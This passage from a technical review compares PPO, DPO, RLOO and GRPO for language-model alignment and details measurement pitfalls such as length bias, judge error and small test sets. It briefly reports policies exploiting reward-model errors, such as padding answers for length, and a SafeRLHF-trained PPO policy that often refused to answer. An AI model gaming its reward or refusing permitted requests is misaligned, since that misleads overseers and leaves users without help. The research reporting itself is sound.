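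But two of the four runs at 1 billion parameters ended with win rates below 20%, even though they had scored higher on the training objective than the other two. One of these policies had started to write sentences without spaces between the words. All four runs used the same settings, so someone who ran only one seed could have concluded either that PPO worked or that it failed. The 1-billion-parameter reward model was a likely contributor, and better PPO settings could not have corrected its errors. Its preferences matched GPT-3.5's only about 40% of the time, which is worse than chance, compared with 73% and 77% for the two larger reward models.

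### Simpler online methods against PPO and DPO

In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) instead responded to PPO's difficulties by arguing that much of the algorithm is unnecessary for language models and that developers should replace it with something simpler.

Their starting point is REINFORCE, one of the oldest reinforcement learning algorithms. It treats a whole answer as one action and raises or lowers its probability in proportion to its reward minus a baseline, here the average of all rewards so far in training. RLOO samples $k$ answers per prompt and uses the average reward of the other $k-1$ as the baseline for each:

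$$A_i = R_i - \frac{1}{k-1}\sum_{j \neq i} R_j.$$

If one of four answers scores 1 and the others score 0, the good answer gets +1 and each of the others gets −1/3. Neither method needs a value network.

The group compared the methods by how often GPT-4 judged their outputs better than the human-written summaries in TL;DR and the preferred answers in HH-RLHF.

| Method | TL;DR, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Pythia 6.9B | HH-RLHF, Llama 7B |
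|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 answers per prompt | 77.9% | 43.7% | 64.1% |
| RLOO, 2 answers per prompt | 74.2% | 47.6% | 62.2% |
| REINFORCE with baseline | 70.7% | 37.9% | 55.3% |
| Vanilla policy gradient | 70.4% | 36.4% | 52.3% |
| PPO | 67.6% | 29.2% | 32.0% |
| DPO | 66.6% | 39.0% | 61.9% |

The conclusion about dialogue depends on which method represents online RL. DPO does far better than PPO on dialogue, by 30 points with Llama, but RLOO beats DPO in every column of the table. Part of RLOO's advantage may come from extra sampling, because it needs more than one answer per prompt, and REINFORCE, which uses only one, loses to DPO on HH-RLHF.

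Vanilla policy gradient keeps PPO's value network and token-level advantages but removes the clipping and fixes a setting called $\lambda$ at 1. This setting controls how PPO estimates a token's advantage. At $\lambda = 0$, the estimate relies on the value network's prediction one token later, and at $\lambda = 1$ it uses the actual score at the end of the answer. Ahmadian's group tried values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1 and found that reward rose with each increase. Clipping mattered little, since it affected less than 5% of the loss on average and removing it did no harm. With Llama, vanilla policy gradient gained 20 points over PPO, which suggests that PPO's reliance on the value network's predictions hurt its performance.

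The group attribute this to how concentrated a fine-tuned language model's token probabilities are. After the first token of an answer, their SFT model placed about 60% of the probability on a single token and more than 90% on the top 16. Lower values of $\lambda$ reduce noise but introduce systematic errors from the value network. When the probabilities are this concentrated, there is less noise to remove, so the reduction does not justify the added errors.

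On HH-RLHF, these results contradict those of Xu's group, whose PPO policy won 42, lost 30 and tied 28 of 100 comparisons with DPO judged by GPT-4. Both groups used 7-billion-parameter Llama models, though from different generations. Xu and colleagues set $\lambda$ to 1, the value that worked best for Ahmadian's group. Ahmadian's PPO policy also wrote very short answers, averaging 16.5 tokens compared with 104.4 for DPO and about 60 for RLOO. A judge comparing such replies with full answers may penalise their brevity as well as their content. Huang found that reward normalisation shortens summaries, so length can depend on a detail of the implementation.

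Results on TL;DR give a rough idea of how much PPO baselines vary. PPO won 57% of comparisons with human-written summaries in Rafailov's experiment, 67.6% in Ahmadian's and nearly 80% in Huang's. The models were similar in size, but Huang's study used GPT-3.5 as the judge instead of GPT-4, so some of the spread does not come from PPO. Still, PPO's win rates in the two studies with a GPT-4 judge differ by about ten points, which is more than the gap between PPO and DPO within either study. DPO led by four points in Rafailov's, and PPO led by one point in Ahmadian's. *Back-to-Basics Revisited*, a workshop follow-up, widened the comparison to sixteen algorithms, with extensive searches over their settings.

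### Whether GRPO removes the problem

GRPO, now a common choice for online training, normalises scores within each group and has no value network. It therefore includes some of these fixes and avoids some of the ways PPO baselines failed in 2023 and 2024.

GRPO still depends on its settings. If the policy solves a problem 1% of the time, 92% of groups of 8 and 53% of groups of 64 contain no correct answer, and their rewards add nothing to the update. Group size therefore matters on hard problems, much as batch size did for Xu's PPO. The learning rate matters too. Lowering it helped stabilise GRPO on stale answers in *Stable Asynchrony*, and the single rate Li used for every method may have held back GRPO or the offline methods.

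### Whether the papers favouring online RL undertuned DPO

Xu and colleagues tuned PPO more extensively than DPO, so their comparison may favor PPO. They tested several versions of PPO, trained it for 5 epochs on dialogue and 16 on code, and kept the checkpoint that scored best on validation data. For DPO, they fixed the learning rate at $10^{-6}$, searched only over batch sizes, and trained for 2 epochs on dialogue and 1 on code.

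They did vary $\beta$ for both methods. On APPS, the scores in this test are averages of pass@5 for CodeLlama 13B.

| Method and task | $\beta = 0$ | $\beta = 0.05$ | $\beta = 0.1$ | $\beta = 0.2$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, HH-RLHF reward | 0.705 | 0.720 | 0.718 | 0.629 |
| DPO, HH-RLHF reward | – | 0.609 | 0.611 | 0.597 |
| PPO, APPS | 13.0% | 14.1% | 15.1% | 14.9% |
| DPO, APPS | – | 12.56% | 12.0% | 12.32% |

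DPO has no entry at $\beta = 0$ because its implicit reward would always be zero. On both tasks, PPO's worst score is higher than DPO's best, so a poor choice of $\beta$ does not explain why DPO scores lower. DPO's scores also vary much less with $\beta$ than PPO's do.

The starting model mattered far more for DPO than for PPO. On APPS, DPO scored 12.8% when it started from an SFT model trained on similar programs, but 0.24% when it started from the pretrained model. PPO scored 15.1% and 13.8% from the same two starting points. Skipping supervised fine-tuning can therefore handicap DPO badly, even when every setting in the DPO loss is sensible. Xu's group avoided this in their main comparisons.

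Xu and colleagues stopped training DPO on code after one epoch because the policy was getting worse. On CodeContest, it wrote meaningless fragments and solved no problems. The SFT model it started from could solve some of them, so the run had collapsed, much as two of Huang's small PPO runs did. The cause may be DPO itself or a learning rate that was too high for this task, but the experiment used only one learning rate, so we can't tell which. The HH-RLHF result is stronger evidence against DPO, because there DPO clearly improved on the SFT model but still finished well behind PPO.

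Ahmadian and colleagues are open to the same criticism. They searched over three learning rates for RLOO and two for PPO but list no search for DPO, and they chose checkpoints by reward-model score. RLOO's two-point lead over DPO with Llama is small enough that a better learning rate for DPO might have erased it. Its 11-point lead on TL;DR is less likely to disappear with tuning. Huang's group also trained DPO models, to test how well the implicit reward predicts human preferences, and found it less accurate than an ordinary reward model. But they used the reward model's learning rate and PPO's $\beta$ instead of tuning these settings for DPO.

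Ivison's group is less exposed on both counts, because they tuned the two methods separately.

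## Judges, answer length and other measurement errors

Researchers can tune DPO and PPO equally well and still misjudge the difference between them because of errors in scoring. Some of these errors are as large as the gaps reported in the early comparisons.

### Both methods make answers longer

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *A Long Way to Go*, trained Llama 7B with PPO on three preference datasets. WebGPT contains human judgments of long answers to open questions, Stack contains technical questions with labels derived from upvotes, and RLCD contains dialogues with synthetic labels. To separate the effect of length from other improvements, they sorted answers into buckets 20 tokens wide and compared the average reward before and after PPO within each bucket, where longer answers cannot explain a gain.

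They also ran PPO without a learned reward model. The reward was $1 - |\mathrm{len}(y)/L - 1|$, which depends only on how close an answer's length is to a target $L$. Language-model judges then compared the resulting answers with the SFT model's.

| | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average tokens, SFT model | 100 | 203 | 59 |
| Average tokens, DPO | 164 | 248 | 68 |
| Average tokens, PPO | 230 | 257 | 94 |
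| Share of PPO's reward gain not due to length | 2% | 53% | 27% |
| PPO's win rate against the SFT model | 58% | 58% | 63% |
| Win rate with the length-only reward | 56% | 59% | 64% |

Stack answers were already near the length limit, which may be why length accounts for less of the gain there. On all three datasets, the length-only reward came within two points of the learned reward model.

The judges' preference for long answers only partly explains the win rate from training on a length-only reward. On WebGPT, this training produced answers averaging 118 tokens with a 56% win rate, while picking the longest of eight SFT answers produced longer answers, averaging 141 tokens, but a win rate of only 48%. Training must therefore have changed more than length. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the KL penalty helped by discouraging repetitive padding. The experiment is stronger evidence that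 these reward models captured little besides length than that PPO won only because the judges prefer long answers.

The preference data had a mild bias toward length, with labellers choosing the longer answer in 56% to 63% of pairs. But across eight answers to the same prompt, the reward model's score had a correlation of 0.55 to 0.72 with length. On Stack, balancing the training pairs by length produced a policy that wrote 148 tokens on average and beat standard PPO in 57% of comparisons. On RLCD, the balanced version lost to standard PPO.

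DPO also lengthens answers. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, trained Pythia 2.8B on HH-RLHF and TL;DR. Chosen answers in HH-RLHF average 79.6 tokens and rejected ones 75.7, yet standard DPO produced answers about twice as long as those in the data. The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the dataset's preference pairs, but length explained 30% to 46% of the reward's variance on the policy's own answers. The bias therefore appeared mainly on answers unlike the training data, much as a reward model's errors do in PPO.

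Park's group added $\alpha(|y_w| - |y_l|)$ to the difference inside DPO's sigmoid, where $|y|$ is an answer's length in tokens. With $\alpha = 0.01$ and a chosen answer 50 tokens longer than the rejected one, the predicted preference starts at 62% instead of 50%, which weakens the push to raise the longer answer's probability. The added term shortened answers considerably without a statistically significant change in win rate at the same $\beta$. On HH-RLHF, the standard run reached its best win rate within the first tenth of an epoch, when its answers were already almost twice as long as the SFT model's. The run with the added term improved steadily for two epochs and finished with a higher win rate, using less than 40% of the KL budget. *Length Desensitization in Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) reports a similar result for another variant of the loss, with answers 10% to 40% shorter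 and better performance.

A judge's bias towards longer answers can favour either DPO or PPO. It would favour PPO in Singhal's experiments, where PPO's answers were longer, and DPO in Ahmadian's, where PPO's answers were far shorter.

### How length-controlled win rates work

AlpacaEval asks a GPT-4 judge to compare a model's answers to 805 instructions with those of a baseline model, GPT-4 Turbo. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) showed in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* how much answer length alone can change the win rate. Telling the baseline model itself to be concise cut its win rate from 50% to 22.9%, and asking it for as much detail as possible raised it to 64.3%.

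Their correction estimates how the judge would have voted if both models' answers had been equally long. It fits a logistic regression to the judge's preferences:

$$P(m \text{ beats } b) = \sigma\Big(\theta_m - \theta_b + \phi\,\tanh\Big(\frac{\ell_m - \ell_b}{s}\Big) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x\Big).$$

The $\theta$ terms represent the general quality of model $m$ and baseline $b$. The middle term is the effect of the length difference $\ell_m - \ell_b$, measured in standard deviations $s$, and the last term accounts for the difficulty of instruction $x$. The length-controlled win rate is the average prediction over all instructions with the middle term set to zero. For example, if two models are equally good, $\phi = 1$, and one always writes answers one standard deviation longer, that model's raw win rate is $\sigma(\tanh 1)$, or 68%, and its length-controlled win rate is 50%.

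Controlling for answer length can erase a large lead. A Mistral model trained with DPO, using the best of 16 samples for each answer, had a raw win rate of 34.9%, compared with 15.8% for the June 2023 version of GPT-4. The Mistral model's answers were more than twice as long. After length control, the Mistral model scored 30.0% and GPT-4 scored 30.2%. In general, the models that fell furthest in the rankings were open models trained with RLHF, while proprietary models, which often write shorter answers, rose. Length may therefore explain part of the early success of DPO models on leaderboards judged by a model.

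Length control also raised AlpacaEval's rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, where people vote on anonymous pairs of answers, from 0.94 to 0.98. But the correction is incomplete, since the baseline's controlled score still ranged from 41.9% to 51.6% depending on whether the prompt asked for brevity or detail, perhaps partly because very concise answers leave out useful information. Very short answers can also bias the regression, which may attribute a loss to brevity when the cause is poor content. When Dubois and colleagues truncated most of GPT-4's answers, length control raised the win rate from 3.7% to 12.2%, even with a safeguard against this trick. It is therefore doubtful that length control would work well for a policy like Ahmadian's PPO, with its 16.5-token answers.

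### Judges and labellers

A judge's random errors can hide a difference between methods even if the judge has no systematic bias. In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) tested language-model judges on about 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena. The best combination of judges agreed with 68.6% of the votes, excluding ties. Suppose a judge matches each human vote with probability 0.69, whichever method wrote the preferred answer. A method that wins 60% of human votes then wins only $0.6 \times 0.69 + 0.4 \times 0.31$, or about 54%, of the judge's votes. Perfect agreement is not a realistic standard, because people also disagree with one another. Still, a small gap under a model judge can correspond to a larger one among human readers.

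Systematic errors can also enlarge a gap. Dubois's group had three models judge the same set of systems. Claude 3 Opus led Mistral Large by 7.7 points when GPT-4 was the judge, by 15.1 when Claude 3 Opus was, and by 2.0 when Mistral Large was. The order stayed the same, but this is only mildly reassuring for comparisons of training methods, because DPO and PPO versions of the same model often differ by less than these systems do.

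The judge may also have supplied the training labels. Open DPO models such as Zephyr-Beta were trained on UltraFeedback, where GPT-4 labelled the preferences, and then evaluated on AlpacaEval and MT-Bench, where GPT-4 was the judge. InstructGPT's PPO training used human labels. A leaderboard comparison of such models therefore changes the labeller as well as the algorithm, and it favours the DPO models because they were trained on the judge's preferences. The size of this advantage is hard to estimate because the models differ in many other ways.

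An experiment by Frick and colleagues gives some idea of how much the labeller matters when the algorithm stays the same. They generated 16 answers to each of 8,000 prompts with Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, had nine reward models label them, and trained one DPO policy on each set of labels. Human voters in Chatbot Arena then compared the policies. The policies scored between 1172 and 1216, with 95% intervals of about ±10 points, and the starting model scored 1178. The best policy would win about 56% of comparisons with the worst, and four of the nine showed no improvement over the starting model. If a DPO model and a PPO model were trained with different labellers, a gap of this size between them could come entirely from the labels. Giving both methods the same pairs, as Ivison's group did, avoids this problem.

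### Grading a policy with its own reward model

If researchers score the methods with the reward model from the online training run, the online policy gets credit for exploiting any errors it has found in that model. An offline DPO policy has had much less opportunity to find those errors, so the comparison favours the online method.

A simple model shows how large the effect can be. Let a score be $S = Q + E$, where $Q$ is true quality and $E$ is the reward model's error. If the two are independent and normally distributed, the expected error in an answer whose score is $s$ above average is

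$$\mathbb{E}[E \mid S = s] = s \cdot \frac{\mathrm{Var}(E)}{\mathrm{Var}(Q) + \mathrm{Var}(E)}.$$

When quality and error vary equally, answers selected for scoring two points above average are only one point above average in true quality. Testing on new prompts does not help, because the reward model makes the same kinds of errors there. A second reward model helps only to the extent that its errors differ from the first one's, and two models trained on the same pairs may share many errors.

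High accuracy on stored pairs also doesn't guarantee that a reward model will judge trained policies reliably. In *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024) trained ten reward models from Llama 3 8B Instruct, each with a different share of the labels flipped. They treated each in turn as the gold model and optimised policies against the other nine. Reward models with similar accuracy led to policies that scored quite differently under the gold model. The rank correlation between accuracy and policy quality was 0.75 for picking the best of several samples and 0.61 for PPO.

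Huang's two failed PPO runs scored higher on the training objective than the successful ones. Xu and colleagues reduced the risk of being misled in this way by scoring HH-RLHF answers with a separate reward model.

### Sampling error on small tests

Mathematics and code have checkable answers, so answer length and the choice of judge affect scores less. Sampling error is often a bigger problem because many of the tests are small. AIME 2024, a popular set of competition problems, has 30 questions, so each is worth 3.3 percentage points. MATH-500 is larger, with 500 questions.

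Suppose one method solves 50% of the questions and another 40%. If we treat their results as independent, the standard error of the difference on $n$ questions is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5 + 0.4 \times 0.6}{n}}.$$

On 30 questions, a ten-point lead has a standard error of 12.8 points and a 95% interval from about −15 to +35, so it is almost meaningless. On 500 questions, the standard error is 3.1 points and the interval runs from about +4 to +16, which makes the same lead convincing.

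The next table applies this calculation to published gaps between DPO and online methods. The 95% margins are for hypothetical tests of 30 and 500 questions or prompts, not for the studies' own test sets.

| Comparison | Gap in points | Margin on 30 | Margin on 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmadian, HH-RLHF with Llama: DPO over PPO | 29.9 | 24.1 | 5.9 |
| Ahmadian, TL;DR: RLOO over DPO | 11.3 | 22.5 | 5.5 |
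| Xu, APPS introductory: PPO over iterative DPO | 10.2 | 24.6 | 6.0 |
| Li, GSM8K at 1.5B: GRPO over DPO | 8.9 | up to 25.3 | up to 6.2 |
| Noukhovitch, chatbot: online DPO over PPO | 4.2 | 25.1 | 6.2 |
| Rafailov, TL;DR: DPO over PPO | 4 | 24.9 | 6.1 |
| Ahmadian, HH-RLHF with Llama: RLOO over DPO | 2.2 | 24.4 | 6.0 |

The first four gaps would still be statistically significant with 500 questions, but only the first would be with 30. The first is also the most likely to reflect very short answers, so a statistically significant result can still be misleading. Detecting RLOO's 2.2-point lead would take about 3,700 prompts. Xu's GPT-4 comparison on HH-RLHF used only 100. PPO won 42 of those and lost 30, but this 12-point lead has a margin of error of about 16 points, so it does not show that PPO was better. The difference in reward scores is Xu's stronger evidence on that dataset.

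These margins are somewhat too wide when both methods answer the same questions, because a hard question tends to be hard for both. But the margins leave out the variation between training runs, which can be much larger, as in Huang's four runs.

Sampling also adds noise, because a model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. In *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning*, Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2025) evaluated a 1.5-billion-parameter distilled DeepSeek-R1 model. It averaged 28.7% on AIME 2024 across ten random seeds, with a standard deviation of 4.8 points, and 84.9% on MATH-500 across three seeds, with a standard deviation of 0.3. They recommend at least ten seeds for small tests. On AIME, averaging ten seeds cuts the sampling noise from 4.8 points to about 1.5, but cannot remove the uncertainty from having only 30 questions. By the formula above,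 the total standard error as a measure of general ability falls only from 8.3 points for one run to about 6.9 for the average of ten.

Evaluation conditions also affect scores. The group found differences of up to 8 points on AIME 2024 when they ran the same model on different computing clusters, and up to 15 points across their tests when they varied the sampling temperature.

Many reported gains from online RL disappeared under standard conditions. Hochlehnert and colleagues found no statistically significant gain for Open-RS, a set of models based on the same distilled DeepSeek-R1, although its developers had reported improvements of 10% to 15%. Of the RL-trained versions of that distilled model they tested, only DeepScaleR improved robustly across benchmarks. RL raised scores substantially when it started from base models. However, Oat-Zero, an RL-trained version of Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rose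 from 64.3% to 79.4% on MATH-500 but only from 8.7% to 8.8% on AIME 2025, which is newer than the model.

### Gains from random rewards

A real improvement on a benchmark may still have little to do with the reward. In *Spurious Rewards* (2025), Shao and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with rewards assigned at random. The review *Checking the Checkers* (2026) reports that accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 21.4 points, compared with 29.1 points with correct rewards. Llama and OLMo 2 models improved little or got worse, and the gains largely vanished on AIME 2025.

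This is surprising because random rewards carry no information about which answers are right, so their effects should cancel out on average. One explanation is that PPO-style clipping prevents them from cancelling. With $\varepsilon = 0.2$, a token with a probability of 0.5 can move to 0.4 or 0.6 before clipping stops the update. For a token with a probability of 0.9, the limits are 0.72 and 1.08. Since no probability can exceed 1, clipping limits only decreases for that token, and random updates tend to make likely tokens more likely. Shao's group argued that this amplified Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code.

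*Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) instead attributes the gain to contamination, meaning the model had seen test problems during pretraining. On this account, clipping helps Qwen retrieve answers it has memorised. Qwen2.5-Math-7B could reconstruct 54.6% of MATH-500 when given 60% of each problem's text, compared with 3.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Random rewards brought no meaningful improvement on RandomCalculation, a set of calculation problems the model had not memorised.

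Neither explanation is settled. *Checking the Checkers* also describes work that found gains in models outside the Qwen family and considers the clipping effect too small to provide a learning signal. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that clipped updates under random rewards mainly change how varied the policy's outputs are. In *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026), two checkpoints of OLMo 2 responded differently to identical answers and random rewards, and the result also depended on whether the prompt contained a maths instruction.

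A large gain for GRPO on an old maths benchmark therefore does not show that the policy learned from online feedback. A control run with random rewards would show how much of the gain depends on correct rewards. In the MATH-500 experiment, correct rewards produced a gain 7.7 points larger than random ones. A fair comparison with DPO would also train DPO on randomly labelled pairs, since it might also benefit from the model's prior knowledge.

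### A checklist for reading a reported gap

- Compare the average answer lengths. If they differ widely, look for a length-controlled score, and read some of the answers if one method's are very short.
- Find out who labelled the training data and who judged the test, and whether both methods learned from the same labels.
- Check whether the reward model used for training also chose the checkpoint or produced the final score.
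- Divide 140 by the square root of the number of test questions. The result is the approximate 95% margin, in percentage points, for two scores near 50%.
- Count the training runs as well as the evaluation runs, and check that their random seeds really differed.
- See whether the losing method at least beat the SFT model. If it did not, suspect a weak baseline or an answer checker that rejected correct answers because of their format.
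- For gains in mathematics, look for a random-reward control and a test that is newer than the model.

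## Code and reasoning tasks with checkable answers

When a task has a checkable answer, a program can run the tests or compare the final number, so neither DPO nor online RL needs a learned reward model. Xu and colleagues reported their largest wins for PPO on competitive programming problems. The closest comparisons from 2025 and 2026 use mathematics and newer models, and iterative DPO does much better in them.

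### Training against a checker

A policy can exploit errors in a learned reward model, such as a preference for long answers. *Ockhamareto* (2026), which uses GRPO to train a model to write unit tests, describes running code as an attractive source of reward because it requires no such model.

Checkers still make mistakes. Tests can miss a bug, and a faulty derivation can reach the right number. These mistakes matter most on hard problems. Suppose a checker accepts 1% of wrong answers. If the policy solves a problem half the time, 99% of the accepted answers are right. If it solves the problem 1% of the time, only about half are, and both DPO and GRPO then train on many wrong answers labelled as correct.

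A more common problem is that many prompts provide no training signal, because a pass-or-fail checker gives every failed attempt the same score. If all the samples for a prompt fail, GRPO's advantages are zero and DPO has no pair to train on. If the policy solves a problem with probability $p$, the chance that $n$ samples include both a success and a failure is $1 - p^n - (1-p)^n$.

| Success rate | 4 samples | 5 samples | 8 samples | 64 samples |
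|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4% | 5% | 8% | 47% |
| 10% | 34% | 41% | 57% | 99.9% |
| 50% | 88% | 94% | 99% | 100% |

These figures apply equally to DPO and GRPO if both draw the same samples. But an offline DPO run samples once, at the SFT model's success rate, while an online run samples the same problems again after the policy has improved. If the success rate on a problem has risen from 1% to 10%, a set of four samples is about nine times as likely to be useful.

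There are several ways to get a signal from hard prompts. *Co-Evolving Policy and Reward for Code Generation* (2026) trains with GRPO on short Python problems and rewards the share of unit tests that a program passes, minus a penalty for errors, so two failing programs can get different scores. If four programs still tie, the method samples up to four more. *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) builds preference pairs by preferring the program that passes more tests, and breaks ties by the number of compilation and runtime errors. However, partial credit also rewards incorrect programs that handle only the easy cases, so the policy may learn to solve only those cases.

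Other methods discard some prompts or change the loss function. *Reasoning Curriculum* (2025) uses DAPO, a variant of GRPO that keeps only the prompts with at least one correct and one incorrect answer. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) points out that KTO, a relative of DPO in which each answer is labeled good or bad on its own, can also learn from unpaired answers.

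### PPO and DPO on competitive programming

APPS divides its programming problems into introductory, interview and competition levels. It has no preference pairs, so Xu and colleagues built them for iterative DPO by sampling five programs per problem and running the tests. When all five programs failed, they used a correct solution from the dataset as the chosen answer. For PPO, they based the reward directly on the test results, with a value of either 10 or 0.

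The metric was pass@5, which counts a problem as solved if at least one of five programs works. A model that solves a problem on 20% of its attempts therefore has a 67% chance of getting credit for it.

| CodeLlama | Method | Introductory | Interview | Competition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Few-shot prompting | 10.8% | 2.0% | 0.8% |
| 7B | SFT | 30.0% | 7.8% | 2.8% |
| 7B | Iterative DPO | 20.9% | 3.4% | 1.3% |
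| 7B | PPO | 29.4% | 7.6% | 2.4% |
| 13B | Few-shot prompting | 23.7% | 5.6% | 2.1% |
| 13B | SFT | 33.7% | 8.7% | 3.6% |
| 13B | Iterative DPO | 33.0% | 8.0% | 2.8% |
| 13B | PPO | 36.4% | 11.5% | 4.6% |
| 34B | Few-shot prompting | 32.8% | 8.8% | 2.9% |
| 34B | SFT | 38.6% | 10.1% | 3.9% |
| 34B | Iterative DPO | 34.2% | 9.3% | 3.7% |
| 34B | PPO | 44.4% | 18.0% | 9.1% |

Iterative DPO scored below the SFT model at every size and difficulty level. PPO improved on SFT only with the two larger models. At 7 billion parameters it was less than a point worse, but at 34 billion it more than doubled the score on competition problems. This dependence on size fits the table of useful samples above, because a stronger starting model passes the tests more often and so receives rewards it can learn from.

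For CodeContests, the group used a measure called 10@1k. The model writes 1,000 programs for each problem. The evaluation runs them on the public tests in the problem description, then submits 10 of them to the hidden tests.

| Model | Validation problems | Test problems |
|---|---|---|
| CodeLlama 34B, SFT | 10.3% | 15.2% |
| CodeLlama 34B, DPO | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| CodeLlama 34B, iterative DPO | 3.5% | 3.2% |
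| CodeLlama 34B, PPO | 19.7% | 22.4% |
| AlphaCode 41B with clustering | 21.0% | 16.4% |

PPO beat AlphaCode, DeepMind's 2022 programming system, on the test problems while writing only Python, though AlphaCode was slightly ahead on the validation problems. The test set has only 165 problems, so PPO's 7.2-point lead over the SFT model (12 problems) has a 95% margin of error of about 8.4 points. PPO led the SFT model by 9.4 points on the validation problems, which makes chance a less likely explanation, but the group also used validation scores to choose the PPO checkpoint.

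A 10@1k score can't be higher than pass@1,000 for the same programs, since both require at least one of the thousand to be correct. PPO's 10@1k score of 22.4% is higher than the 21.4% pass@1,000 that the group reported when testing their changes to PPO, so those tests probably used the validation problems. If they did, ten programs chosen using public tests solved 19.7% of the problems, while ten unfiltered attempts solved 6.8%. The 10@1k score therefore depends mainly on whether any of the thousand programs is correct, which favors a policy that writes varied programs.

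### Whether DPO had a fair trial on code

PPO trained for 16 epochs on code. If the policy wrote one program for each problem in every epoch, it learned from 16 programs per problem, all written by recent versions of itself. The DPO pipeline sampled five per problem.

Many of DPO's chosen answers on APPS also came from outside the model. At 34 billion parameters, the SFT model's five attempts all failed on 61% of introductory test problems, 90% of interview problems and 96% of competition problems. The SFT model probably did better on the training problems, but stored solutions must still have been a large share of the chosen answers on hard ones. In such pairs, the policy can reduce the loss by learning to tell stored code from its own, even if it doesn't learn what makes a program correct. The ordinary DPO run on CodeContests took both its correct and its incorrect programs from the dataset.

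The DPO loss may have added to the problem. *Surgical Post-Training* (2026) argues that DPO is poorly suited to tasks with right and wrong answers because its loss depends only on the gap between the implicit rewards of the chosen and rejected answers. For example, with $\beta = 0.1$, if the log-probability of the rejected program falls by 50 and that of the chosen one by 10, the gap is 4. The predicted preference for the correct program is then 98%, even though the policy has become 22,000 times less likely to write it. The lost probability must go to programs that were neither chosen nor rejected. In the paper's own DPO run, the implicit reward of chosen answers stopped growing late in training while that of rejected answers fell sharply.

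This would explain the meaningless fragments that Xu's DPO policy produced on CodeContests. Xu's group illustrate the same danger with an example of three possible answers, but they did not publish the log-probabilities from the CodeContests run, so the explanation remains a guess.

DPO could have scored higher than the reported 0.0% on CodeContests. The policy started from a model that scored 15.2%, so stopping after a handful of updates would have given a score close to that. Xu's group selected the best PPO checkpoint on validation data but describe no such procedure for DPO. If they had allowed DPO to keep its starting model whenever training made it worse, PPO's lead on CodeContests would have been 7.2 points instead of 22.4. On introductory APPS problems, PPO's lead would have been 5.8 points instead of 10.2 at 34 billion parameters, and it would have had no lead at 7 billion. The results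 show only that Xu's version of DPO failed to improve a code model.

Newer work on code shows that iterative DPO does not always collapse. In *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a model trained with three rounds of DPO solved 57.6% of the easy problems in LiveCodeBench on the first attempt, 14.5% of the medium ones and 8.7% of the hard ones. But that experiment compares methods for learning from preference pairs, so Xu's 2024 experiments are still more direct evidence of how PPO compares with DPO on code.

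### Whether PPO wins "in all cases"

Xu and colleagues claim in their abstract that PPO surpasses the other alignment methods "in all cases". That claim is harder to defend for the two dialogue datasets they also studied.

On HH-RLHF, iterative DPO had a reward of 0.678, compared with 0.611 for ordinary DPO and 0.718 for PPO. Sampling from the model's own answers therefore closed about 63% of the gap between DPO and PPO. When GPT-4 compared PPO with iterative DPO on 100 prompts, PPO won 36, lost 28 and tied 36. Its 8-point lead is half the margin of error. PPO won 57 comparisons against the chosen answers in the dataset, and each version of DPO won 55.

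People also preferred PPO to ordinary DPO, by 45 to 29 with 26 ties. Four people judged each pair, but the 16-point lead is still about the size of the margin of error. The raters agreed with GPT-4 on only 60% of these comparisons. PPO still earned a higher reward than DPO when the group trained both methods on only the helpful-base part of the dataset, though both scores fell, to 0.602 for PPO and 0.544 for DPO. The SFT model scored 0.532.

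SafeRLHF contains more than 30,000 comparisons with separate labels for helpfulness and safety. Xu's group preferred the more helpful answer when both were safe and the safer answer otherwise. The dataset's official evaluation models then scored the policies. Helpfulness scores are relative to Beaver, a model released by the dataset's creators, and a lower harm score is better.

| Llama 2 7B | Helpfulness | Harm | Safe answers |
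|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | −2.12 | 0.00 | 52.1% |
| DPO | −2.86 | −6.82 | 95.8% |
| Iterative DPO | −2.96 | −11.07 | 99.9% |
| PPO | +1.69 | −12.08 | 99.5% |

Iterative DPO matched PPO on the share of safe answers but was far less helpful. Its share of safe answers rose from 86.7% after the first round of training to 99.9% after three more, but its helpfulness barely changed. With Llama 1 7B, iterative DPO beat PPO on both safety measures, with 100.0% safe answers against 98.6% and a harm score of −11.86 against −10.22, but PPO was again much more helpful.

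The ordinary DPO result has a flaw that isn't visible in the main table. Its scores are identical to those of a DPO run that used only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer. The safe answer always wins in those pairs, so they contain no direct information about which of two safe answers is more helpful. PPO's scores, by contrast, match those of a run on the full dataset. The appendix includes results for both methods on all three versions of the data.

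| Training pairs | DPO: helpfulness | DPO: safe answers | PPO: helpfulness | PPO: safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −1.62 | 71.8% | +1.69 | 99.5% |
| Without pairs of two unsafe answers | +2.46 | 80.8% | +5.88 | 92.6% |
| Only pairs with one safe and one unsafe answer | −2.86 | 95.8% | −8.04 | 94.9% |

PPO did better on the first two versions and worse on the third, where its harm score was also worse, at −4.51 against −6.82. Xu and colleagues explain that the reward model had learned only about safety, so the policy often refused to answer. The comparison isn't quite even, because the PPO runs appear to have started from an SFT model that lacked the extra training on safe answers given to DPO's starting model. When both methods started from the model with this extra training and used all the pairs, PPO reached +4.47 and 99.6%. PPO was stronger on SafeRLHF when the preference data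 described both goals, but it was also more vulnerable to a reward model that omitted one of them.

### Mathematics with newer models

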